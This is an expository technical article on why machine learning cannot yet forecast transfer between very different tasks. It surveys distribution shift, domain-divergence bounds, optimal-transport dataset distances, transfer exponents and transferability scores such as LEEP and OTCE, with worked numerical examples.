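# Why machine learning cannot yet predict transfer between very different tasks, and what that means for behaviour outside the training distribution

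## What transfer is and what a forecast of it would have to deliver

In machine learning, transfer is the change in performance on one task (the target task) that comes from training on another (the source task). Engineers routinely rely on it. For example, they take a network that has learned to sort ordinary photographs and train it a little further on medical scans, because labelled scans are scarce and some of what the network learned from photographs usually carries over.

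Predicting how much carries over is harder. Suppose an agent, a program that chooses actions, has mastered Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. Anyone with enough computers can train it on StarCraft II, where a single player runs an economy and commands an army, and measure how much the earlier training helps. A forecast would have to give a figure with a margin of error before the first StarCraft II match. Forecasts would also be needed for enough pairs of tasks that other people could check whether the results fell within the margins as often as they should.

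### Source, target and the practice in between

The question about the two games is incomplete because it doesn't specify how much StarCraft II the agent gets to play before it is scored. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by this amount of practice. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains an agent by rewarding outcomes instead of giving it examples to imitate.) In zero-shot transfer, the agent gets no training on the target task. In few-shot transfer, it gets a handful of attempts. In sample-efficient transfer, it trains on the target at length but needs less of this training than an agent starting from scratch.

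Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "zero-shot" strictly, to mean that the agent has had no training in the test environments and no data from them. Their standard illustration is Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels of that same game. Between distant tasks, zero-shot transfer may not be well defined, because a network built for one game's observations and commands cannot play another game until somebody designs a translation, which then becomes part of the experiment.

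RL researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition rules that determine how one state leads to the next. The source and target tasks can differ in any of these components. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. One can change the positions it can take, the force its joints can exert, the physics of its world, or the reward, for instance by adding a penalty for sharp acceleration. These changes are mild compared with the gap between Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which differ in every component.

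Transfer can also do harm. Negative transfer is a change for the worse, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a definition precise enough to compute. Let A be a training algorithm, S the source data, T the target data, and R the expected error on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

the error with the source data minus the error of the same algorithm without it. If the gap is above zero, the source data hurt. The insistence on the same algorithm matters: if one compared a transfer method with the best method anybody had for the target alone, a difference in algorithms could pass for an effect of the source.

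Negative transfer therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the two tasks, and Wang and colleagues argue that it also depends heavily on how much labelled target data there is. If there is none, a learner without source data can do little better than guess, so adding source data can hardly make the result worse. When labelled target data is plentiful, even a slightly different source can reduce performance. A forecast of transfer has to specify the algorithm and the amount of labelled target data, not only the two tasks.

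### When the data changes

We can forecast a model's accuracy very well when the new data come from the same source as the test data. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right. We can then estimate statistically that its accuracy on further examples from that source will be about 90 per cent, give or take two percentage points. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, average error on a sample approaches the true error as the sample grows, provided that the sample and the later data follow the same joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and answers y.

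A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later is a distribution shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate three basic kinds by asking which part of P(x, y) moves:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, and the rule linking input to answer, P(y|x), stays put. Tamang and colleagues give the case of a classifier that learned dogs from pictures taken on grass and now meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.
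- In prior probability shift the answers change in frequency, while examples with a given answer look as they did before. A spam filter trained on mail that was half spam goes to work where only 10 per cent is spam, to take the example in *Machine Learning Q and AI*.
- In concept shift the rule itself changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and a compliment to mascara, an example from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models.

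In the spam case, suppose a phrase is four times as common in spam as in honest mail. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message with that phrase is spam are four to one, or 80 per cent. If a tenth is spam, the odds fall to four to nine, or about 31 per cent. A filter fitted to the first mix will therefore give badly wrong probabilities on the second, even though spam and honest mail each look the same as before. Someone who knows the new frequency of spam can correct the probabilities with a one-line calculation.

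Often nobody knows which correction to make. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) points out that one cannot tell beforehand whether the inputs or the class frequencies have shifted, and that models built on the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. Choosing between the assumptions requires information from outside the data. Causal knowledge is sometimes enough. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so during an epidemic it is reasonable to expect more patients with the disease and roughly the same symptoms in each.

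Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Many writers use "label shift" for a change in frequencies, whereas *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for a change in the rule, which is the harder case. According to the same review, if the input includes a note of the domain ("this is a review of mascara"), the rule no longer has to change when the domain does. Instructions to a language model serve the same purpose when the task itself changes, which is one reason a single model can take on many tasks without contradiction.

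Inputs and rule can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this combination only for completeness, describing such shifts as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The later language review calls it full shift and is less pessimistic, since a new kind of input need not contradict anything the model learned earlier. Its examples include training on music before training on language. Most pairs of distant tasks belong in this category. The two games differ even more, because P(x) is defined over a different kind of input in each.

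Out-of-distribution (OOD) is the usual label for inputs or tasks that the training data did not represent. Formally, any difference between the training and test distributions counts. In practice, people apply the label to whatever looks new to them, which can mislead. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tests in which models had to predict properties of materials from a group missing from their training data, such as every compound of some chemical element. On one large database, a graph-based neural network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in formation energy for 85 per cent of the left-out elements. When Li and colleagues looked at how the models represented the materials, they found that most of the left-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The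 materials on which the models did fail, including compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, lay mainly outside those regions.

Part of the explanation is how a model encodes an element. Several models represented each element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an unseen element still resembled familiar ones. A language model that took element names as text did well on ordinary tests but worse than the other models on most of the left-out elements, possibly because nothing in its input marked one element as similar to another. The distance to a target task therefore depends on the learner as well as on the tasks. Outsiders often cannot check this distance for large language models, because they cannot see the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies studies without this check as "assumed shift".

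### Measuring transfer after the fact

Once an agent can train on the target task, researchers can measure transfer by comparing the learning curves of two copies, one trained first on the source task and the other trained from scratch. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists the usual ways to compare the curves. Jumpstart is the difference in score before any training on the target. Time to threshold is the amount of practice each agent needs to reach a chosen score. Total reward is the area under each curve, and final performance is the level at which learning settles.

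These can conflict about one and the same pair of tasks. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for two agents learning the same target game:

| Matches played on the target (millions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| After training on the source | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 |

Transfer gives a head start of 30 points but lowers the final score by 15. Adding up the seven scores as a stand-in for total reward gives 360 for each agent, so the source training made no difference on that measure. Time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen, since the source-trained agent reaches 40 points a million matches sooner than the other agent but reaches 60 a million matches later. The table also illustrates the claim by Wang and colleagues about target data, because the benefit shrinks with practice and then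 turns into harm.

Taylor and Stone describe a weakness in each of these measures. A head start does not measure learning at all. Comparing final performance assumes that learning has finished, which is hard to establish; the source-trained agent above is still improving at six million matches, so its deficit of 15 might shrink. Any threshold is partly arbitrary. Total reward depends on when one stops counting. After three million matches the totals are 155 and 100, a 55 per cent advantage for the source-trained agent, but after six million the advantage is gone. The percentage can also change when the agents' play does not. Adding ten points to both agents' scores at every checkpoint reduces it from 55 to 39.

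Whether transfer saves training also depends on whether the source training is counted. Suppose the agent played five million matches of the source game, then reached 40 points in the target game one million matches sooner than an agent trained from scratch. Someone who wanted only the target skill would have used four million extra matches in total, while someone who already had the trained agent would have saved one million. Taylor and Stone accept both ways of counting, provided that the researcher says which one applies.

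They recommend reporting several measures together, which is a demanding standard given that only 27 of the 270 papers in a later review by Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Procedural Content Generation*, showed gains on all four. They also concede that none of these measures suits comparisons across domains, which is more awkward for forecasting. Thirty points in one game is a different quantity from thirty in another, so a tool meant for arbitrary pairs of tasks would need a common unit.

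The generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's scores on the source and the target, cannot replace a comparison with an agent trained from scratch. Kirk and colleagues note that a model performing at chance on both tasks has a gap of zero, and that an easy target can hide a real failure to generalise. The absolute score on the target still matters. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, ask for predictions of both the model's final performance and how much of it is due to the source. In the table, the source-trained agent reaches a respectable 75 on the target but scores lower than the agent trained from scratch.

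### What a forecast needs

All these measurements require running the target task. This is practical when the target is a game on a server, but difficult when training is very expensive, impossible when the target does not exist yet, and dangerous when a car that learned to drive in simulation has to be tried on real roads. Prediction is meant for these other cases. A useful tool should rely only on what is known before anyone tries the target, predict how much transfer will occur, state its error, and have a track record on pairs of very different tasks.

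The restriction on inputs still allows some knowledge of the target, such as the rules of StarCraft II, its list of commands or a description of its maps, but not scores from agents already training on it. Many existing tools fall in between. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* that measures of transferability generally apply what the source model has learned to the target task and compute how well the two fit. This takes much less computation than full training and is often all an engineer needs, but someone must already have collected target data, usually labelled with the right answers.

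An amount gives more information than a ranking. Sorkhei and colleagues judged 23 such measures by how well they ranked the results, which is sensible if the aim is to pick the best of several candidates. But a ranking can be perfect whether every candidate gains forty points or every candidate loses some, and anyone deciding whether to train on the source at all needs to know which.

A forecast needs a stated error so that it can be checked, and the error must be narrow enough for the forecast to be useful. Anyone can already forecast "no transfer, give or take the whole scale" between Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because that range covers every possible result. A forecasting tool is useful to the extent that its intervals are narrower than this and still contain the true result as often as stated. Checking this takes many pairs of tasks, and the forecaster must not pick them after seeing the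 results.

The pairs in that record must also be far apart in the sense that matters to the learner. The materials study shows how easily a test can look distant but turn out to be close. On the targets that actually lay outside the training data, Li and colleagues found that more data or longer training helped only marginally and sometimes made predictions worse. A rule about the benefits of scale drawn from the easier targets would therefore have failed on these.

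## Mathematical distances between tasks and why they stop being informative

One would expect a model to do worse on tasks that are further from the one it trained on. Turning this expectation into a forecast requires a measure of distance and a rule that converts distance into an error rate. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) supplied both for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews.

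### A ceiling on the target error

Apart from a correction for limited samples, their result is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that the trained model gets wrong. The divergence d compares the inputs of the two tasks and ignores their labels. Any two classifiers of the type in use (two linear classifiers, say) disagree with each other on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

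Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of source inputs wrong. The largest gap comes from two classifiers that disagree on 10 per cent of source inputs and 40 per cent of target inputs, so ½d is 0.30. Some single classifier gets only 1 per cent wrong on each task, so λ is 0.02. The target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.

The same numbers show why this works. On source inputs, the model is wrong on 5 per cent and the best joint classifier on 1 per cent, so they can disagree on at most 6 per cent. On target inputs, their disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher, or 36 per cent. The joint classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of target inputs, so the model is wrong on at most 37 per cent. This is an upper limit, so the model may well do much better.

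An advantage of d is that researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. They mix inputs from both tasks and train another classifier, a discriminator, to tell which task each input came from. If the discriminator is right half the time, it is only guessing, and the estimate of d is 0. If it is right 65 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0.6, as in the example. If it is always right, the estimate is 2, the largest value d can take.

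### What happens when the inputs look different

When d reaches 2, the middle term alone is 1, and the bound in the example becomes 0.05 + 1 + 0.02 = 1.07. This is uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1. A small neural network could learn to tell screenshots of Dota 2 from screenshots of StarCraft II, or Finnish sentences from Japanese ones, almost without error, so d is close to 2 for both pairs. The bound for any such pair is about 1 or more, whether transfer between the two tasks is excellent or absent.

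The ceiling becomes useless well before that point. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other kinds of product as the source. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate from tossing a coin, even though all the reviews were in one language on one website and λ was small enough to ignore. Over these short distances, the theory still ranked the sources reasonably well, because classifiers trained on more distant sources made more mistakes on clothing reviews.

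It also gave a rule for when to stop using source data. With values close to those in the review experiment, the formula puts the limit at about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that, it is better to train on the target data alone, even if the source data is unlimited. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The experiment showed the same kind of turning point, but it used too little data to test the formula's numbers.

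More powerful models make the divergence larger, because d is the largest gap over all pairs of classifiers of a given type, and allowing more classifiers can only raise it. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls such bounds loose because the maximum runs over every pair. Many of those pairs include classifiers that training would never produce.

A richer set of classifiers can lower λ, but nobody can calculate λ without target labels. Suppose the source task is to pick out favourable reviews and the target task is to pick out unfavourable ones from the same set. The inputs are identical, so d is 0. But any classifier that is right about a review on one task is wrong about it on the other, so λ is 1, and a model with 5 per cent source error has 95 per cent target error. Nobody could discover this from unlabelled reviews, and people who try to estimate a model's accuracy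 on new data without labels face the same problem. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

Engineers have found the bound more useful for designing training methods than for predicting transfer. To reduce d, they can train a network to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a discriminator cannot tell them apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) lists uses of this approach in video analysis, speech recognition and language understanding. The paper also warns that the approach has no hope of success if λ is large, and derives a lower limit on λ for every method of this type.

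### Moving one dataset onto another

A more useful distance would keep growing after two datasets stop overlapping, and would take labels into account. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed one with both properties. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another at the lowest cost, where the cost depends on how much earth moves and how far. To apply it to two labelled datasets:

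1. Represent every input as a list of numbers, its features, so that any source input lies at some distance from any target input.
2. Represent every label by the cloud of inputs that carry it. The distance between two labels is the cost of moving one cloud onto the other. To save computation, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi treat each cloud as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, for which a formula gives the cost.
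3. Combine the two distances for each pair of examples, like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If the features are 3 apart and the labels 4 apart, the examples are 5 apart.
4. Find the cheapest way to move all the source examples onto the target examples. That cost is the distance between the datasets.

The method can compare tasks whose labels don't correspond, such as a dataset of cars and a dataset of dogs. The features do have to correspond, which in the basic version means that both tasks have the same number of features and that a distance between a source input and a target input is meaningful. For text, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi met this condition by running every sentence through BERT, a pretrained language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The method also requires labelled target data, but no training on either task.

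Over short distances, the measure predicted transfer well. Among five sets of small images (handwritten digits from two sources, letters, Japanese characters and items of clothing), the distance correlated strongly with how much pretraining on one set reduced errors on another. One set of digits, MNIST, was unexpectedly closer to the letters than to the other digits, and pretraining on the letters reduced errors on MNIST the most. The correlation also held for seven text datasets, where pretraining on the wrong source often made performance drastically worse.

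To turn such a distance into an amount of transfer, however, one has to measure transfer for several pairs of datasets and fit a line. That line is specific to the family of datasets, the features and the model used, and nothing in the method guarantees that a line fitted to small images holds for text, let alone games. For Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the distance would depend on how one game's inputs were translated into the other's. Neither game has a fixed dataset to transport, because what an agent sees depends on how it plays. For features that are not directly comparable, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi suggest an extension that would compare the pattern of distances inside one dataset with the pattern inside the other. Researchers have also proposed distances for MDPs, but these distances have other problems.

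### Transfer has a direction

The optimal-transport distance and d are the same from A to B as from B to A, but the difficulty of transfer can depend on direction. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, trained a network on one task, continued training on another, and measured how far its weights travelled before it came close to its final accuracy. The path length was 554.2 from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 20.6 in the opposite direction. Task2Vec, a method that describes each task by how sensitive a trained network is to changes in its weights, put the two tasks 0.149 apart in both directions. A symmetric measure, even if well calibrated, has to give the same forecast for both directions.

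Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, built the direction of transfer into their measure, the transfer exponent. The following example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. A learner has to find the test result above which a patient needs treatment, and the correct cut-off is the same in both tasks. If the learner sets the cut-off too high by an amount t, it misclassifies the patients whose results fall in the gap. In the target task, patients' results are spread evenly, so the misclassified patients make up a share t of the total. In the source task, few patients have results near the cut-off, so the share is only t³.

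A source error of 0.001 therefore allows t to be 0.1, giving a target error of 10 per cent. If the tasks are swapped, a source error of 0.001 means that t is 0.001, and the target error is one in a billion. Both tasks have the same inputs and the same correct rule, but only one supplies many examples in the region where precision matters.

The general definition uses excess error, meaning error above that of the best model in the class. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which, with some constant C,

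(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C × (source excess error)

for every model in the class. In the example ρ is 3 and C is 1. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives a plain reading of the exponent, in which n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples. If ρ is 1, a million source examples are worth about a million target examples, up to a constant. If ρ is 2 they are worth about a thousand, and if ρ is 3 about a hundred. The exponent can also fall below 1, in which case source data are worth more than the same amount of target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of clean laboratory data that help with a noisy task in the field.

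The exponent can also show that transfer is easy when older measures do not. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, target inputs from 0 to 1, and the cut-off is ½ in both. Half of the source inputs lie outside the target's range, and the rest are just as informative as target data, so ρ is 1 and C is 2. A divergence of the older kind comes to ¼, which wrongly suggests that target error can never fall below 25 per cent, however much source data there is.

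This analysis is difficult to apply to distant tasks because it assumes that the best source model is also a best model for the target. If it is not, one has to add the excess error that model makes on the target. For two games with different rules and commands, this excess could easily be all of the error.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) give a more general account in *Help Me Help You*. They ask how badly a model can do on the target if its excess error on the source is at most ε. They show that many established measures, including the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues, a basic optimal-transport distance and the transfer exponent, are upper limits on this worst case. A model trained with a little target data may do much better than the worst case. For example, one image classifier may recognise objects by shape and another by background colour, and both may do perfectly on the source.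 A few target examples can be enough to rule out the second. Hanneke and Kpotufe say that their measures of relatedness are unknown in advance and impractical to estimate, so they design learning methods that do nearly as well as if the values were known. These methods can help someone learn the target task, but they don't provide a numerical estimate of transfer before training.

### The same tasks, different learners

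Distances also change with the learner, as they did in the materials study. In one example, the source inputs are scattered around a small circle and the target inputs around a larger one with the same centre, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes in both. Hanneke and Kpotufe use a case like this to show that transfer can be perfect between tasks that share no inputs. If the learner can draw only straight lines through the centre, d is 0, because any such line divides both circles in the same proportions. If it can also draw circular boundaries, it can separate the source inputs from the target inputs perfectly, and d rises to 2. Success on the target then depends on which boundary the learner chooses, because various curved boundaries fit the small circle without error but divide the large one in different ways.

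Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning at Stanford, said in an interview (Imbue's *Chelsea Finn, Stanford*, 2022) that when thinking about the distance between tasks, "we can't decouple it from the model and what's being learned". On this view, two tasks are close if what a model happened to learn for one works for the other, and far apart if it learned something else.

Gao and Chaudhari tried to define a distance between tasks that depends on the learner as well as the data. Their method gradually changes the source data into the target data, trains the network along the way, and measures how far its predictions move. When they replaced a small network with a larger one, all the distances between five groups of images (herbivores, carnivores, flowers and two groups of vehicles) became shorter. They suggest that a large network learns features that are redundant for the source task but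 useful for a different one. Optimal-transport distances computed from the images without their labels did not track how hard it was to retrain the network. But computing Gao and Chaudhari's distance already produces a network trained on the target task, so there is no longer any need to predict transfer.

In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) first defined the distance from one task to another without reference to any particular network, as the length of the shortest program that turns a good model of the first task into a good model of the second. This distance can be different in each direction, since someone who has solved a complex task may need to add very little to solve a simple one. Because such quantities are hard to use in practice, Achille and colleagues replaced program length with the amount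 of information in a network's weights, which depends on the type of network and the training method. They also describe tasks that are close by this measure but that training cannot get between, because it moves in small steps and can get stuck on the way.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left the model out of their distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), which speeds up their approach, criticises model-based distances for depending heavily on the choice of model and requiring it to be trained fully on each dataset. The survey of transferability by Wang and colleagues mentions a further argument for leaving the model out. If source models are large enough and well trained, the choice among them may make no significant difference, so one could define the distance between two datasets by the best model available. This is plausible when the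 candidates are similar networks and the aim is to choose among nearby sources, but much less so for distant tasks, where success may depend on which of many equally good solutions to the source task a network has found.

### Distance as measured transfer

If distance depends on the learner, we could define the distance from task A to task B by how much training on A helps a model with B. The more it helps, the shorter the distance. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) formalises the comparison of one learner with and without the extra data as learning efficiency. Under this definition, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, and the tasks need no common features beyond those the model requires.

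Doing this for every pair in a collection gives a map of tasks, which might have arithmetic problems in one region and translation in another. Such a map can show unexpected neighbours and help an engineer choose what to train on. But making it takes a lot of computation, because fifty tasks make 2,450 ordered pairs and a fifty-first adds another hundred. Achille and colleagues raise the same objection to fine-tuning a model for every pair.

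Task distances measured with one model may also not hold for another. Gao and Chaudhari measured how hard it was to retrain a small and a large network between the same five groups of images. Their statistic for agreement between the two sets of distances was 0.21, compared with 0.39 when they compared the larger network's distances with themselves, and chance could explain a result of that size (p = 0.20). Five tasks are too few to settle whether distances carry over between models, but anyone who wants to reuse them for a later model has to show that they still hold.

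For pairs of tasks already on the map, the proposal is circular as a forecast, because "A helps little with B because they are far apart" only restates the measurement. The map forecasts something only if the measured pairs can be used to fill in the others, and ordinary geometry is not a safe guide for this. On a road map, two towns that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other, but this rule need not hold for tasks. Practice at arithmetic may help with word problems, and practice at word problems may help with reading comprehension, because word problems involve both skills. It does not follow that arithmetic helps with reading comprehension. The program-length distance of Achille and colleagues does obey this rule, up to a constant, but they acknowledge that their computable version lacks several of the original's properties.

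Whether a map extends to new pairs therefore has to be tested, by hiding some of the measured pairs, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the measurements. Hiding single pairs is an easy test, because each of the two tasks still appears in many other measurements. Predicting results for a task that is missing from the map is harder, and harder still if all the tasks like it are missing too. For Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a convincing map would have to include transfer between many other games, some as different from each other as these two, and predict those results correctly when they were hidden.

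## Scores for choosing a pretrained model

An engineer who needs an image classifier can download many pretrained networks, but the one that is strongest in general may not be the strongest on aircraft or skin lesions. Trying them all takes a lot of computation. For each of 11 networks, *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) searched over four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, for a total of 220 training runs on a single target dataset. A transferability score is a quickly computed number that should rank the candidates roughly correctly without those runs.

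Transfer depends on what a network happened to learn, so most of these scores measure how the trained network responds to labelled target data.

### Translating old labels into new ones

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, show a network the target pictures and let it answer with the labels it already knows. (LEEP stands for log expected empirical prediction.) Suppose a network can only tell cats from trucks, and the target task is to tell foxes from tractors. Here are invented outputs for four target pictures:

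| Target picture | Network's probability for "cat" | Network's probability for "truck" | Translated probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Fox | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Tractor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Tractor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "cat" probabilities add up to 2.0, and the two foxes account for 1.6 of that, so "cat" translates as fox with probability 0.8 and as tractor with probability 0.2. "Truck" translates the other way round. For the first fox, the probability of the right answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The LEEP score is the average natural logarithm of the last column, here −0.39. In general,

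LEEP = average over target examples of log Σ P(right label | z) × p(z),

where the sum runs over the source labels z, p(z) is the probability that the network gives to z for that example, and P(right label | z) comes from the translation.

The best possible score is 0. A network that gave "half cat, half truck" for every picture would score log 0.5, or −0.69. The names of the labels don't matter. A network that confidently labelled every fox a truck and every tractor a cat would still score 0, because its answers separate the two classes.

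Nguyen and colleagues prove that if an engineer freezes the network and trains only a new final layer, the best such layer fits the target examples at least as well as the translation does, provided that the layer can reproduce the translation. A high score therefore means that some new layer will fit those examples well. A low score doesn't rule this out, because a new layer can use features that the old labels don't capture.

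*PACTran* (2022), which proposes rival scores, criticizes LEEP for building its translation and testing it on the same data, which makes the score behave more like training error than like error on new examples. Suppose a network with 1,000 labels confidently put each of 250 target pictures under a different label. Every translation would then be certain and the score would be 0, the best possible, even if the target labels were random.

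LEEP tracked accuracy closely in tests with plenty of data. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random. The correlation between LEEP and accuracy was always close to or above 0.94, whether they retrained only the final layer or the whole network. On tasks with five classes and 50 pictures per class, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. H-score, an earlier measure of how much of the variation in a network's internal features the target classes explain, did better than LEEP on these small tasks when the source was CIFAR-10. When the source was ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, H-score had no detectable relation to accuracy.

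The high correlations are partly due to differences in the number of classes. Tasks with more classes are harder, and they also get lower LEEP scores whatever the network. A network whose outputs carry no information about the correct class scores −0.69 if there are two equally common classes and −4.61 if there are 100. Differences in the number of classes alone can therefore make a score correlate well with accuracy.

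### Domain difference and task difference

In testing their own score, OTCE, Tan, Li and Huang (2021) checked what happens when the number of classes stays the same. OTCE separates two obstacles to transfer. The source and target pictures may look different, and their categories may not correspond. Tan and colleagues measure the first, the domain difference, as the optimal-transport distance between the features that the source network produces for the two sets of pictures.

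The same calculation matches source pictures with target pictures, and these matches give the task difference. If the target pictures that match cats are nearly all foxes, the source label is a good guide to the target label and the task difference is small. If they are half foxes and half wolves, the source label leaves a coin toss. The formal measure is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the target label for someone who knows the source label. The score combines the two differences:

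OTCE = λ₁ × domain difference + λ₂ × task difference + b.

Tan and colleagues fitted λ₁, λ₂ and b to accuracies they measured on a tenth of the target tasks. The output is therefore a predicted accuracy, which LEEP does not provide. But the right weights can vary between pairs of domains, so Tan and colleagues fitted them separately for each combination of source and target domains. Predicting accuracy for a new combination therefore requires measuring some transfers between those domains first.

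The main tests used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in clip art, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. When the target tasks had between 10 and 100 categories, the correlation with accuracy averaged 0.97 for OTCE, 0.92 for LEEP and 0.86 for H-score. When every target task had 50 categories, the averages for OTCE and LEEP fell to 0.58 and 0.43, and H-score's correlations turned negative. Much of the correlation in the first case therefore came from differences in the number of categories.

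OTCE was still useful for choosing a source. Among four networks trained on different styles of picture, it identified the best one 86 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for LEEP and 25 per cent for guessing. It was always right when the targets were photographs or sketches, but only 41 per cent of the time when they were clip art.

Another approach describes the tasks without using the candidate networks. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) runs every task through the same "probe" network. It retrains the network's final layer on the task, then estimates how much the predictions would change if each of the other weights changed slightly. Averaging these sensitivities within each filter (a small pattern detector in the network) gives every task a list of numbers of the same length. Tasks that depend on the same filters get similar lists.

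Achille and colleagues call the plain distance between two lists, which is the same in both directions, "ill-suited" to choosing a model. They note that pretraining on a broad, complex task such as ImageNet often works better than pretraining on a closer but simpler one. So they subtract a complexity bonus of 0.15 times the source task's distance from a trivial task. Suppose source A is 0.20 from the target and 0.30 from the trivial task, while source B is 0.25 from the target and 0.80 from the trivial task. The adjusted distances are 0.155 for A and 0.13 for B, so B is the better choice by this measure, even though it is further from the target.

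The factor of 0.15 came from experiments with one probe network, and the adjusted distance still doesn't depend on which candidate network is being considered. To account for differences between candidates, Achille and colleagues learn a correction for each one from its past results. They report that this selects a network nearly as good as the best available, with much less computation than trying them all.

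### Measuring every pair

Several groups have measured transfer between all the tasks in a collection and looked for patterns. Zamir and colleagues pioneered this in computer vision with Taskonomy (2018). They retrained source networks on each target task and turned the results into a table of task affinities, which they used to reduce the need for labelled data.

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, measured transfer between 33 language tasks and tried to predict it. Eleven tasks involved classifying or rating texts, eleven involved answering questions, and eleven involved labelling words, for instance by part of speech. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on a source task and then on a target task, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on the target task. They ran over 3,000 experiments, using three combinations of full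 and reduced training sets.

With only 1,000 target examples, the best source from the same group of tasks improved performance by an average of 47 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the target had its full training set. These averages use the best source for each target, chosen after the results were known, so an arbitrary source would do worse. Sources from other groups often helped too. When target data was limited, learning to tag parts of speech led to very large gains on DROP, a set of reading questions that require steps such as counting. Vu and colleagues found this hard to explain.

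No single factor, such as the amount of data or the similarity of the tasks, predicted the gains in every setting. The most successful predictor combined a version of Task2Vec for language with a comparison of the texts themselves. For each target, Vu and colleagues ranked all 32 possible sources and noted where the truly best one appeared. Random ordering would put it at 16.5 on average. With full source data and limited target data, the results were:

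| Target tasks | Average position using combined predictor | Average position using size of source dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| Word labelling | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Classification | 8.2 | 9.8 |

This is good enough to produce a useful shortlist, but the average position worsened to 11.4 for classification tasks when both source and target had limited data. The predictor also missed the benefit of word labelling for DROP, the kind of unexpected transfer people most need a tool to find.

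*TASKWEB* (Kim, Asai and colleagues, 2023) measured transfer among 22 language tasks with seven combinations of model and training method, in about 25,000 runs. Results were more alike between different sizes of the same model than between different model families. Only 97 of 210 pairs of tasks had transfer of the same sign in both directions, so knowing that task A helps task B is of little use in predicting whether B helps A.

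Chains of tasks were more informative. If A helped B and B helped C, even slightly, then A helped C in 88 per cent of cases, rising to 97 per cent when both links were stronger. Geometry does not guarantee this, so it is a real finding about these tasks. But it covers only whether A helps C, not how much, and only chains in which both links are helpful.

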